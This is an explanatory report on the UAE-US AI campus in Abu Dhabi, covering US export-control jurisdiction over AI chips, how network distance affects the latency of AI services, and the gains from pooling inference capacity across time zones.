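# Serving the world's AI from one hub: latency, access and control of American chips abroad

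## What does it mean to serve the world's AI from one place, and what makes computing power American?

A data centre in one country can run AI models for people in many others. A hub is a site, or a cluster of sites in one country, that does this mainly for users abroad, and the country it stands in is the host country. The UAE-US AI campus in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, is among the largest hubs planned. Its chips come from Nvidia, a Californian company, and the United States claims authority over where such chips go, who rents them and what they are used for, even when the chips and their users are in other countries.

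Calling this computing power American needs some explaining, since most of the chips are made in Taiwan and will run on a campus in the Gulf.

### One request, from Nairobi to Abu Dhabi and back

Suppose a woman in Nairobi opens her bank's app and types a question about a loan. She is the user, and the bank is the business offering the application. The bank's software adds text to her question, perhaps the loan terms and an instruction to discuss only banking, and sends both to a model developer, the company that trained the AI model and sells access to it. The software also sends an account key so the developer knows to bill the bank.

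The developer's routing software then picks a data centre with spare capacity. If that is in Abu Dhabi, it is about 3,400 km away in a straight line, and the cable route is somewhat longer. A cloud operator runs the machines there, which use chips from a chip designer, and the data centre's owner supplies the building with power and cooling. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The chips process the question's tokens together, then produce the answer one token at a time, each depending on all those before it. The tokens go back through the developer and the bank to her phone.

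In Abu Dhabi, most of these parties are already known. Nvidia designs the chips. Khazna Data Centres builds and runs the buildings. It belongs to G42, an Emirati AI group controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser. Oracle and OpenAI are to operate the computing cluster, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is also the model developer. G42 probably owns the chips, according to *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centres.

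Each party usually sees only part of what happens. The bank knows who the woman is. The developer sees her words and the bank's account, but usually not her name. A cloud operator that only rents out machines knows its tenant but may know little about the tenant's customers. The building's owner sees only its electricity use and heat, and Nvidia may see nothing after it sells the chip. This makes the chain hard to police, because the party easiest for a government to reach is often not the one that knows what happened.

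### Training and inference

The chips performed inference for the woman in Nairobi, which means they ran a finished model to answer her request. Training comes earlier and creates the model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts or performs well on huge amounts of data. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. The chips constantly exchange results, so the connections inside the data centre matter a great deal, while connections to the public hardly matter. Training produces a file of weights, which the developer can copy to wherever it wants to run the model.

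Inference needs a connection to users for as long as the service runs, because it must receive each question and return each answer, whereas training yields a single product that can be carried away. A training site can therefore be anywhere with enough power, while an inference hub also needs good cables to its users and must be close enough to them that they will tolerate the delay.

Training and inference are different tasks, but they can mostly run on the same equipment. The chips that answer loan questions by day could train a model at night. When a government approves a foreign site for inference, the site could therefore also use its chips for training, unless the government attaches conditions and has some way to check them.

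### The campus in Abu Dhabi

Presidents Donald Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed attended the unveiling of the campus on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), described 5 gigawatts (GW) of data centre capacity on 10 square miles. G42 would build it and several American companies would help to operate it. The industry measures sites by the electricity they can draw, and 5 GW is about a quarter of the UAE's current demand, as Zanon (2026) noted in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. The department reserved the computing power for US "hyperscalers" (very large cloud companies) and approved cloud providers. The two governments also promised to strengthen know-your-customer checks, in which a supplier establishes who a customer is and what it wants the service for.

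Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster inside the campus, was announced a week later. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, G42 would build the cluster, OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, Nvidia would supply its Grace Blackwell GB300 systems, and Cisco would provide networking and security. The Japanese investor SoftBank was also a partner. The first 200 megawatts (MW), a fifth of the cluster and a twenty-fifth of the campus, would go live in 2026.

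The Department of Commerce described "latency-friendly services" for the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km (2,000 miles) of the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* gives the same radius and says "up to half". Nairobi lies slightly outside that radius. Neither statement includes a calculation, and the number of people living within the radius doesn't establish how quickly a data centre can respond to them.

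Reports differ on how much of the campus $30 billion would cover. The National, in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the Gulf* (2026), gave "more than $30 billion" as the price of the whole 5 GW campus. Reuters, in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), gave $30 billion for the 1 GW cluster alone. Reuters's account is much more likely to be right, since Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW costs $37.9 billion, including chips.

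In December 2025, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi investment company Mubadala, expected all 200 MW of Stargate UAE's first phase to be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). In May 2026, the UAE's ambassador in Washington said that a first batch of advanced AI chips had reached the country (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). A Khazna executive said that by August builders had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and were fitting them out, and that customers would get their capacity before the end of the year (Khaleej Times, *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict*, 2026).

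Epoch AI's entry, updated on 18 November 2026, gives the newest status. It lists the site as under construction with 0 MW running, and projects 200 MW for December. The 0 MW figure is uncertain because Epoch's latest satellite image dates from November 2025, and its timeline since then relies on company statements and the pace of a similar building in Ajman, another emirate. Still, nobody had announced an opening by the time of that update. As of early December 2026, the first phase looks close to finished, has missed the third-quarter target, and is not known to be serving anybody.

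Epoch expects the two buildings to hold the equivalent of 253,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the full gigawatt to hold the equivalent of about 2 million around January 2028. Plans for the other 4 GW are less certain. Reuters' sources say that, following Iranian attacks on the Gulf in 2026, the UAE will probably spread that capacity over several sites. G42 says work is going to plan. Even if the campus were split up, it would still be a hub, because all its sites would be in one country.

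### What makes the chips American

The legal basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the act lets the Commerce Department keep a list of sensitive items and require a licence for moving them. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A licence permits a particular transaction or set of transactions, often with conditions.

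The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) work in two steps. The first is to decide whether an item is "subject to the EAR", which means the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. The second is to decide whether the particular transaction needs a licence, and many items subject to the EAR don't need one. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, in the version of August 2026, gives several ways an item can be subject to the EAR. Everything inside the United States is, and so is every item of US origin, wherever in the world it now is. A foreign-made product can also be subject to the EAR because of its US content, usually when controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or 10 per cent for a few heavily sanctioned destinations.

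A chip from a Taiwanese factory may fit none of these descriptions, but US law can still cover it under the foreign direct product rule, which depends on how the chip was made. The rule applies if the chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, such as chip design programs. It also applies if an essential piece of equipment in the factory, including testing equipment, is the product of American technology. Because advanced chip factories depend on American machines, this second condition is very broad and can bring a chip under US law even if its designer, maker and buyer are all foreign.

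The rule for advanced computing chips also depends on where the chips are going, and BIS has changed which destinations it covers. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the agency's rewrite of its first chip controls, extended the rule to more countries. By August 2026 the text covered chips bound for "any location worldwide". BIS has since rescinded the January 2025 regulation known as the AI Diffusion Rule, and the rescission may narrow that reach again. "American-origin compute" therefore means computing power from chips that US export law covers, regardless of where they were made or where they are now.

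American jurisdiction over a chip continues after delivery. Sending a chip out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a reexport. Shipping Nvidia servers from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi is therefore a reexport, as would be shipping them on to Nairobi. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses the item, or for what, within the same foreign country. If G42 passed a rack of servers to another firm in the UAE, that could need American permission. The EAR apply on top of local law, so a hub has to comply with both.

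Whether a movement of chips needs a licence depends partly on the country. BIS sorts countries into groups, each with its own licensing and review policies, according to Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE*. Group A:5 contains close partners, and D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be in several groups at once, as the UAE was when it belonged to two of the D groups. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) moved the UAE into A:5 in July but kept the licence requirement for advanced chips, except for approved organisations.

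Licensing also depends on the company. Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumes that it will refuse licences for advanced chips bound for Macau or a D:5 country and grant them for other destinations. The favourable presumption does not extend to restricted-country companies, which are those with headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters there. If the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company wanted chips for a building in Abu Dhabi, it would not get the favourable presumption, because its parent is based in Beijing. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that certain licence requirements apply to these companies wherever they are, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). A Chinese investor's minority stake in an Emirati company would not by itself make it a restricted-country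 company, because the test depends on where the company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters.

### Measuring a chip

BIS does not control every chip, so it needs a measure of power. Its main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations, so the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works with. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it can work at several bit lengths, the highest score counts.

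For the H100, Epoch AI's figures supply the speed. It equates 2.021 million H100s with 4.00 × 10²¹ eight-bit operations per second, or about 1,979 trillion for each chip. Two operations make a step, so MacTOPS is about 989.5, and

TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 ≈ 15,800.

The H100 runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, but the numbers are twice as long, so its TPP score is the same. TPP includes bit length so that a designer cannot lower a chip's score simply by quoting its speed at another precision. In October 2023, BIS set its main threshold at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's score. However, TPP leaves out how fast a chip can read its own memory, which often limits how fast it generates tokens during inference, so two chips with equal scores may serve users at quite different speeds.

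### Four things a government can control

Arguments about "controlling AI exports" often go wrong because the speakers have different exports in mind. The four possibilities are the chip, the computing power rented on it, the model's weights, and the model's answers.

Because a chip is a physical object, customs officers can stop it and inspectors can count it, but once it has left for another country, getting it back depends on the people who hold it. The seller still has some control over hardware that needs software keys to run. The EAR control a key in the same way as the hardware it unlocks, so if BIS later imposes a licence requirement on a customer, the next key needs a licence as well.

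Rented computing power is a service. The customer sends work over a network and gets results back, and the chip never moves. Rules about shipping fit this kind of remote access badly, because a company that isn't allowed to buy a chip can look for one to rent in a third country. BIS aimed a new rule at such rentals in November 2026. Remote access does have one advantage for whoever imposes the controls, since a cloud operator can cut it off in seconds.

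A model's weights are a file, and a hub needs a copy to run the model. Anyone who steals that copy can run the model elsewhere, on any chips with enough memory, and no later order will bring it back. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to bring the weights of some advanced models under export control. It extended the direct product idea by treating the data centre as the factory and the model as its product, so a model trained on American chips anywhere could have fallen under US law. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, though the rule formally remained in place for well over a year, as the law firm Pillsbury explained. Weights published for anyone to download are much harder to control, because the EAR generally exclude published software and technology.

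Answers are the hardest to treat as exports, because there are billions of them and most, like the reply about the loan, contain nothing that the EAR would count as technology. A reply with detailed instructions for making a controlled item might count. In practice, the model developer decides what the model will answer and for whom, and the business offering the application can add its own limits.

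A rule about one of the four kinds of access can leave the others open. A company from a restricted country might be unable to buy an H100 but still be free to download a published model and run it on Chinese chips. It might lose its rented servers in Abu Dhabi but keep using a chatbot that runs on the same machines, unless the developer has blocked it too. The woman in Nairobi, who will never own a chip or download a model's weights, depends entirely on the last of the four.

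## How much does distance slow an AI service down?

Every answer travels about 3,400 km from Abu Dhabi to the woman in Nairobi. She would hardly notice the delay in a typed chat. The delay is more disruptive in a spoken conversation, and it can add up to a lot of time when software queries a model dozens of times in a row.

### The physical floor

Data cross continents as pulses of light in glass fibre, at about 200,000 km a second, or two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Round-trip time is the time a signal takes to travel from user to data centre and back, so over fibre it can't be less than

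least round-trip time = 2 × distance ÷ 200,000 km per second

That comes to one millisecond (ms, a thousandth of a second) for every 100 km between the two ends. Nairobi is at least 34 ms from Abu Dhabi. The minimum is about 32 ms at the edge of the 2,000-mile (3,219 km) radius that OpenAI and the US government advertise for the campus, and 200 ms on the far side of the Earth, 20,000 km away.

Actual routes are slower because cables follow coastlines and seabeds instead of straight lines, and the equipment along the way adds a little delay. Traffic also has to pass through places where network companies have agreed to exchange it, which may be in a third country well off the direct path.

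Stargate UAE is not known to be serving anyone yet, so the best available figures come from other data centres in the country. Microsoft publishes median round-trip times between the regions of its cloud service, Azure, which has two regions in the UAE. These are the times from its UAE Central region in June 2025. The floors use approximate straight-line distances from Abu Dhabi to the city or state in brackets.

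| Azure region | Distance | Physical floor | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central India (Pune) | 2,100 km | 21 ms | 43 ms |
| South India (Chennai) | 3,000 km | 30 ms | 46 ms |
| Southeast Asia (Singapore) | 5,900 km | 59 ms | 80 ms |
| South Africa North (Johannesburg) | 6,300 km | 63 ms | 256 ms |
| East US (Virginia) | 11,400 km | 114 ms | 184 ms |
| Brazil South (São Paulo) | 12,100 km | 121 ms | 283 ms |

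Johannesburg is only slightly farther from Abu Dhabi than Singapore is, but the round trip takes three times as long. A year earlier, in June 2024, Microsoft had measured 104 ms to Johannesburg. It gives no reason for the increase, but traffic between the Gulf and South Africa had probably lost its direct route and was going through Europe. Microsoft's 2025 round-trip times were 101 ms between the UAE and southern France and 153 ms between southern France and South Africa, which add up to 254 ms.

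These times also describe one company's private network, and the public internet can be slower. WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics Yangon and Dubai*, which records small test messages sent between cities, shows about 139 ms in spring 2025, although Yangon is closer to the Gulf than Singapore is. The Myanmar earthquake struck the same week as this measurement and may have slowed the connection. WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics Dubai and Caracas* shows 267 ms and 280 ms on two days in April 2025.

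Short distances can be slow too. Brazzaville and Nairobi are about 2,400 km apart, so a round trip through fibre takes at least 24 ms, but WonderNetwork's *Global Ping Statistics Brazzaville and Nairobi* usually shows about 129 ms. The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of city. Kentik, which sells network monitoring, found that a signal from Shanghai took 82 ms to reach Microsoft's cloud in South Korea and 356 ms to reach Google's. A hub's operator may reduce delay more by buying better routes than by building a thousand kilometres closer to its users.

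Users already put up with delays of this size. Treo's *Round-Trip Time*, a November 2026 survey of about 50,000 popular websites by a seller of speed-testing tools, found that at the median site, three-quarters of visits had round-trip times of 147 ms or less on phones and 92 ms or less on desktop computers. Much of this delay comes from the user's mobile network or home connection. Microsoft's figures leave that part out, and a nearer data centre would not remove it.

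### The parts of a response

The round trip is one of several delays between pressing "send" and reading the last word of the answer. Before any text moves, the app may have to open a secure connection. This usually takes two round trips, one to establish the link and one to agree on encryption, though QUIC, a newer protocol, does both in one. An app that keeps its connection open skips this step. Cloud companies can also shorten the setup by connecting the user to a small nearby site that already has a connection to the distant data centre. Microsoft's *Latency is the new currency of the cloud* lists Nairobi and Lagos among such sites. The question still has to travel the whole way to the model.

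At the data centre, the request waits in a queue until the chips have room for it. Inference then has two phases. During prefill, the chips read the prompt and produce the first token, and during decoding they generate the rest. *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) explains that prefill is limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic, while decoding is limited by the speed of their memory. The two phases can therefore speed up at different rates as hardware improves.

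Adding the parts together gives

total time = (s + 1) × R + Q + P + (N − 1) × g

where R is the round-trip time, s the number of extra round trips needed to open the connection, Q the time in the queue, P the prefill time, N the number of tokens in the answer, and g the time to generate each token after the first. Without the last term, the formula gives the time to first token, the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer.

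Distance affects response time only through R. The data centre sends each token as soon as it is ready, without waiting for the user's device to confirm the previous one, so a 1,000-token answer from Abu Dhabi does not need 1,000 round trips. A distant user sees the answer start later, but it then arrives at the same speed as for a user nearby.

Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt* (2026) roughly estimates the other terms. Queueing takes 5 to 20 ms when the service is quiet and 50 to 300 ms or more when it is busy. Prefill takes 50 to 150 ms for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 200 to 800 ms for one of 8,000. In its worked example, the first token arrives after about 350 ms, including 40 ms for the network. Cisco sells network equipment, so it has no obvious reason to understate the network's importance.

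Generation speeds vary far more. Cisco gives about 25 ms per token for Claude Opus 4.6, roughly 7 to 12 ms for some other leading models, and 0.47 ms for an open model on unusually fast hardware. Newer models have since replaced several of these, but the spread matters more here than the individual figures.

### Three uses, near and far

The table below applies the formula to users 20 ms, 80 ms (about the time from the Gulf to Singapore) and 280 ms (about the time to Brazil) from the data centre. The inputs are illustrative, and the connection is already open in every case. The chat example uses Cisco's example figures for queueing and prefill, which total 310 ms including splitting the text into tokens, followed by a 300-token answer at 10 ms per token. The voice example allows 400 ms to detect that the speaker has finished, run the model and begin the reply. The agent, a program that works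 through a task by calling the model repeatedly, makes 50 calls in sequence, each with one second of inference.

| | 20 ms away | 80 ms away | 280 ms away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat: first token | 0.33 s | 0.39 s | 0.59 s |
| Chat: full answer | 3.32 s | 3.38 s | 3.58 s |
| Voice: pause before each reply | 0.42 s | 0.48 s | 0.68 s |
| Agent, tools beside the model | 50.0 s | 50.1 s | 50.3 s |
| Agent, tools beside the user | 51 s | 54 s | 64 s |

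In the chat, the user in Brazil waits about a quarter of a second longer for the first word, with no further delay after that. The answer would take three seconds to generate and 50 seconds to read at 6 tokens a second, which Agrawal and colleagues give as a typical reading speed. A new connection would add two more round trips, so the first token would reach the user in Brazil after 1.15 seconds.

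Many models now reason before they answer, and commercial services often hide the reasoning tokens. *Reasoning Language Model Inference Serving Unveiled* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the time to the first visible token. If a model generates 1,000 hidden tokens at 10 ms each, the user waits ten seconds before seeing anything, so it matters little whether the data centre is in Abu Dhabi or nearby.

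Delay makes up a larger share of the total time when answers are short. In the Microsoft chat traffic that Agrawal and colleagues examined, the median answer was 41 tokens long. Under the same assumptions as before, an answer of that length takes 0.73 seconds nearby and 0.99 seconds from Brazil. Code completion, in which a model suggests the next few words as a programmer types, is even more sensitive to delay, because the median output was 8 tokens and a suggestion is of little use once the programmer has typed something else.

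A spoken conversation is harder to serve from a distance because the delay recurs at every turn. People normally leave gaps of no more than a few tenths of a second, so a pause of 0.68 seconds may sound like hesitation, and the user may start talking again. If a user in Brazil interrupts by saying "stop", the voice keeps talking for at least 280 ms, because the word has to reach the data centre and the response has to travel back.

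Steady timing also matters for voice. Agrawal and colleagues note that voice services can work with a lower token rate but are badly affected by stalls. On one bad run between Brazzaville and Nairobi, WonderNetwork measured round trips of 175 to 353 ms. An app can smooth out such variation by holding back some sound before playing it, but the user then waits longer for every reply. A voice service from Abu Dhabi to India looks fast enough at 43 to 46 ms plus the local connection, while one to Brazil would probably feel slow.

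For the agent, the location of its tools can matter more than the location of the user. These tools are whatever it uses between calls to the model, such as a search engine, a database or a folder of code. If they are in the same data centre as the model, only the instruction and the final result cross the ocean, which adds 280 ms to a 50-second job. If they are near the user, every step crosses the ocean and the round trips add 14 seconds.

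Suppose the Nairobi bank uses an agent to check loan applications. The agent might need the bank's records at every step. The bank could copy them to Abu Dhabi, if the law lets it move them out of Kenya, or have the agent request several records at once to make fewer round trips. Similarly, a programmer whose files are on a laptop can either copy the project to the hub or wait for a round trip each time the agent opens a file.

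Distance hardly affects many tasks, such as summarising documents overnight, generating a video, or a software task that an agent works on for hours with everything it needs close at hand. By contrast, a robot that has to react to a falling object needs its fastest controls on board, because even a perfect cable to a hub 3,000 km away would add 30 ms of delay, not counting the model's computing time.

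### Distance against the queue

Companies that run models in several regions have to choose a site for each request. *GORGO* (Toniolo, Thorstenson and Dinesh, 2026) tested how to choose. A router, the program that assigns requests to sites, ran in Ashburn, Virginia, and could send each request to Ashburn, Frankfurt or Seoul, where identical pairs of Nvidia chips ran the same open model. The requests imitated real traffic, and their prompts averaged about 7,000 tokens. For each site, the router added up the network delay, the queue and the part of the prompt that the site had not already read. A site that handled the earlier turns of a conversation can reuse the work of reading them.

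Toniolo and colleagues put delays between regions at 10 ms to 1 second. Distance alone cannot explain a 1-second delay. Seoul is about 11,000 km from Ashburn, so a round trip through fiber takes at least 110 ms, and Microsoft's median between its eastern US and central Korean regions is about 190 ms. The rest of a 1-second delay is probably due to congestion or slow handling at one end.

The router did somewhat better than the common practice of always returning a conversation to the same site. On two later half-hour stretches of traffic, it cut the 95th-percentile time to first token, the wait that only one request in 20 exceeds, by 15.5 and 6.9 per cent. In one trial, the router's calculations ignored the queue, and it sent every request to the nearest site. First tokens arrived sooner than under any rival method, but the 95th-percentile time for a complete answer rose to 12.5 seconds,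 compared with 2.6 seconds under a simple rule of choosing the site with the fewest requests in progress.

A hub with spare chips can therefore respond faster than a crowded data centre nearby. By Cisco's figures, moving from a busy queue to a quiet one can save 280 ms or more, enough to cover the round trip between the Gulf and Brazil. *GORGO* has a lead author who works at Modal Labs, a company that rents out chips for AI, and it tested only three sites and a fairly small model. The basic trade-off between distance and queueing doesn't depend on the author's employer or the test's scale.

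In *PlanetServe*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2025) measured much longer routes. Their system runs inference on computers contributed by many organisations, and it hides users' identities by passing messages through a chain of other users' machines. To measure the added delay, they rented 14 small Amazon machines, put each hop in a different region and sent realistic prompts through them 4,000 times. Across four US regions, opening a session took 169 ms on average and each later exchange took 93 ms. Across five regions in North America, Asia, Europe and South America, opening a session took 577 ms and each later exchange took 920 ms.

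Fang and colleagues call these delays modest compared with the time the model needs, though they accept that people may notice them in fast interactive uses. That description is fair for a long answer but understates the effect on a voice call. But 920 ms is very pessimistic for ordinary service from one hub, because a request does not need to pass through relays on four continents.

### Will faster chips make distance matter more?

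Cisco concludes that inference will have to move closer to users. In its example, an agent calls a model 100 times with a delay of 50 ms in each direction, which adds up to 10 seconds on the network. Cisco calculates that this is 10 per cent or less of the time spent on inference for most current chips, but 25 to 45 per cent for the fastest hardware. It tells telecommunications companies, which buy its equipment, that the move is an opportunity for them.

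As chips get faster, network delay takes up a larger share of the total time. If the chips in the 50-call example became five times faster, inference would take 10 seconds instead of 50. With the tools near a user in Brazil, the whole job would take 24 seconds, including 14 seconds of network delay. Moving the model closer could then save that user more time than buying still faster chips.

Even so, faster chips shorten the total wait. The job in Brazil takes 24 seconds instead of 64, and the network still accounts for 14 of them. Faster chips also encourage developers to let models reason for longer, which uses up some of the time saved and shrinks the network's share again.

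Cisco's conclusion also depends on where the agent runs. The 50 ms in its example is the delay between the agent and the model, and an operator can remove nearly all of it by running both in the same building. If the agent's tools and data can move, the argument supports putting agents in the hub as much as putting models near users. The case for nearby models is strongest when the tools and data can't move, as with a factory's machines, a hospital's records or a live conversation. Countries with many such uses will want some computing power nearby, even if a distant hub handles the rest.

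### Does half the world live within 2,000 miles?

The Commerce Department and OpenAI both suggested that about half of humanity lives within 3,219 km of Abu Dhabi. *UAE-US AI Campus announced as Trump visits Abu Dhabi* (Combs, 2025) repeated the department's figure. A rough count does not support this estimate. The table uses rounded 2025 national populations and includes only the parts of each country within that distance.

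| Inside the circle | People |
|---|---|
| India, except much of the east | 1.25 billion |
| Pakistan, Afghanistan and Nepal | 0.33 billion |
| Middle East, including Iran and Turkey but not Egypt | 0.39 billion |
| Egypt, most of Sudan, Ethiopia and the rest of the Horn of Africa, with small areas farther south | 0.33 billion |
| Central Asia, the Caucasus and nearby parts of Russia, Ukraine and China | 0.15 billion |
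| Total | 2.45 billion |

The world had about 8.2 billion people, so the circle holds roughly 30 per cent of them. The estimates for countries that the circle cuts through could be off by tens of millions, but errors of that size would not make the claim true. Kolkata, Dhaka, Colombo and Nairobi are all outside the circle. Adding the rest of India and all of Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Kenya would bring the total to only about 2.9 billion, or 35 per cent, which is still more than a billion people short of half.

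The error matters less than it might seem, because the edge of the circle has little to do with who can use the service. Singapore is 2,700 km beyond it but only 80 ms from Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, which is fine for chat and probably for voice. Johannesburg is only slightly farther from the UAE than Singapore, but was 256 ms away in 2025. Either delay is acceptable for a typed question to a bank. For a voice service, customers in Nairobi or Dhaka could judge the delay much better from the cable route and the local network than from the distance to Abu Dhabi.

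## What is gained by concentrating capacity, and what is lost when a site is hit?

Distance adds only a fraction of a second to most users' wait, so an operator can choose where to put its chips largely on other grounds. The chips are too expensive to leave idle, and serving several time zones can keep them busy through hours when a single country would use them little. But an operator that keeps all its chips in one place can lose them all at once. Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and some of the data stored there was permanently lost.

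### Sharing chips across time zones

Suppose a company serves India and Brazil, where the clocks are eight and a half hours apart. At India's busiest hour, Indian users need 100 racks of chips and Brazilian users need 30. At Brazil's busiest hour, Indian users need 40 and Brazilian users need 80. If each country has its own chips, the company must buy 100 + 80 = 180 racks. If they share, it needs only enough for the busiest combined hour, 100 + 30 = 130 racks, or 28 per cent fewer. Sharing would save nothing if both countries were busiest at the same time.

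This calculation works wherever the racks are. All 130 could be in Abu Dhabi, or India and Brazil could have 65 each. If they were split, India would send 35 racks' worth of work to Brazil at India's peak, when Brazil has exactly 35 racks to spare.

*SkyLB* (Xia, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a University of California, Berkeley paper later retitled *SkyWalker*, uses real traffic to estimate the saving. The traffic comes from part of WildChat, a public collection of a million chatbot conversations labelled by country. Load varied over the day by a factor of 2.88 to 32.64 within single regions, but by a factor of only 1.29 when five regions were combined. Buying enough chips for the combined peak cost 40.5 per cent less than buying enough for each region's own peak.

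They also considered renting extra chips by the hour. Amazon charged $98.32 an hour for a machine with eight H100s, or $37.56 with a three-year commitment. Even with perfect forecasts and no delay in starting machines, hourly rental would have cost 2.2 times as much as the shared pool.

The SkyLB system puts at least one load balancer, a program that assigns requests to chips, in every region. A request goes first to the nearest balancer, which sends it to a local copy of the model if one is free. A copy counts as full once requests are waiting to join the batch in progress. If every local copy is full, the balancer forwards the request to another region that has a free copy and a short queue, favoring one that has probably already processed the start of the same conversation. The balancer in that region then assigns the request to a machine.

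In tests with up to 12 copies of a small model spread across the United States, Europe and Asia, SkyLB processed 1.12 to 2.06 times as much work as rival systems, though much of that gain came from better queueing and reuse. A separate test compared sharing requests across regions with keeping each request in its own region. It simulated American working hours, with 120 clients in the United States and 40 each in Europe and Asia, and divided the chips equally among the three regions. With sharing, nine copies did about as much work as 12 without it, a saving of 25 per cent. But the test covered only a period when demand was concentrated in the United States, not a whole day, and an operator without sharing would probably have put more than a third of its chips there. The size of the saving depends on the traffic and on how well the operator's chips were already placed.

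SkyLB pools demand across several sites, so its results support sharing capacity between sites rather than concentrating it at one. Xia and colleagues keep chips near users and send requests abroad only when local chips are full. They reject even a single central load balancer, because it would add delay and its failure could stop the whole service.

Combined traffic also has peaks. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests from about 315,000 users of one commercial platform between April 2025 and April 2026. Traffic was still heaviest in the afternoon and evening by Universal Time, especially on weekdays, and lighter overnight and at weekends. Those busy hours cover the working day in the Americas and the later part of the day in Europe. A hub in Abu Dhabi that drew most of its users from India and the Gulf would have an even narrower spread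 of time zones. It would need customers in the Americas to use its capacity at night, and they would notice the delay from distance most.

Some existing data centres have room when others are crowded. Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, sent more than 900,000 very short requests to the same Claude model in six Amazon regions. Typical waits for the first token rose with distance, but among the slowest 5 per cent of requests, users in London, Virginia and Oregon had the shortest waits when they sent requests to another continent. London was slower during its own daytime, while Oregon showed no daily pattern. Connection times stayed steady, so queues at the data centres are the most likely cause of the delays, though they could not see inside Amazon's system to check.

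### Who chooses where a request runs

Cloud companies already share chips in this way. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, once shared them only within broad areas such as the United States, the European Union or Asia-Pacific. It added worldwide routing for one Claude model in September 2025, according to its *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025). The customer chooses either worldwide routing or one of the broad areas, and Amazon chooses the data centre. AWS charges about 10 per cent less for the worldwide option. The customer can check afterwards in AWS's logs where each request ran.

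Microsoft lets customers choose whether their requests are processed anywhere in the world, within a zone covering either the United States or the EU, or in a single region. Timewell, a consultancy, quotes a later version of Microsoft's page that adds an Asia-Pacific zone. Microsoft also charges half price for batches of requests that can wait, which it aims to finish within 24 hours. Such work suits a distant hub because it can be done while users near the hub sleep.

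Model developers offer similar choices. According to Anthropic's *Data residency*, requests to Claude may run in any available part of the world by default, but customers can restrict them to the United States for 10 per cent more than the standard rate on newer models. The French developer Mistral charges the same premium to keep processing in the EU or the United States, according to its *Regional inference*.

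These price differences are smaller than the savings in *SkyLB*, partly because a customer who insists on the United States still shares a very large pool, but they suggest that companies value the freedom to move work. Customers' location requirements also limit the demand a hub can attract. A European bank that pays to keep its requests in the EU won't use Abu Dhabi's chips, however many are idle. *SageServe* (2025), a study based on Microsoft's cloud, pooled only American data centres to avoid questions about which country's law governs the data.

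### Why build one very large site?

Time zones explain why a company would share chips, but the main reason it might put so many of them in one place is power. A data centre needs firm power, meaning electricity available at any hour, and few grids can supply gigawatts of it at short notice.

If the Abu Dhabi campus ran at its maximum of 5 GW all year, it would use about 44 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, more than the UAE's Barakah nuclear plant produces. Barakah's four reactors generate around 40 TWh a year, or about a quarter of the country's needs, according to Khaleej Times' *How Barakah nuclear plant gave UAE a head start* (2026).

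Talal Al Kaissi, an executive at G42, told the newspaper that building nuclear power from scratch for the campus would have taken more than ten years. Barakah gave the UAE a head start, but others already use its electricity, so a 5 GW campus would still need a lot of new generation.

Getting power quickly matters more than getting it cheaply. At an illustrative 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a one-gigawatt site costs about $440 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that building the site costs $37.9 billion, or $7.6 billion a year spread over five years. Halving the electricity price would save about $220 million a year, roughly what the operator would lose by leaving the site idle for 11 days.

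A big site can also go up fast once its power and permits are in place. Greg Jasmin, Khazna's chief commercial officer, told Khaleej Times that the first two buildings were enclosed about 12 months after the project was announced. Hundreds of pieces of equipment were already stored on site when the war began, which helped work continue. Jasmin's job is to sell space there, but Epoch AI's later projection also implies an unusually fast build.

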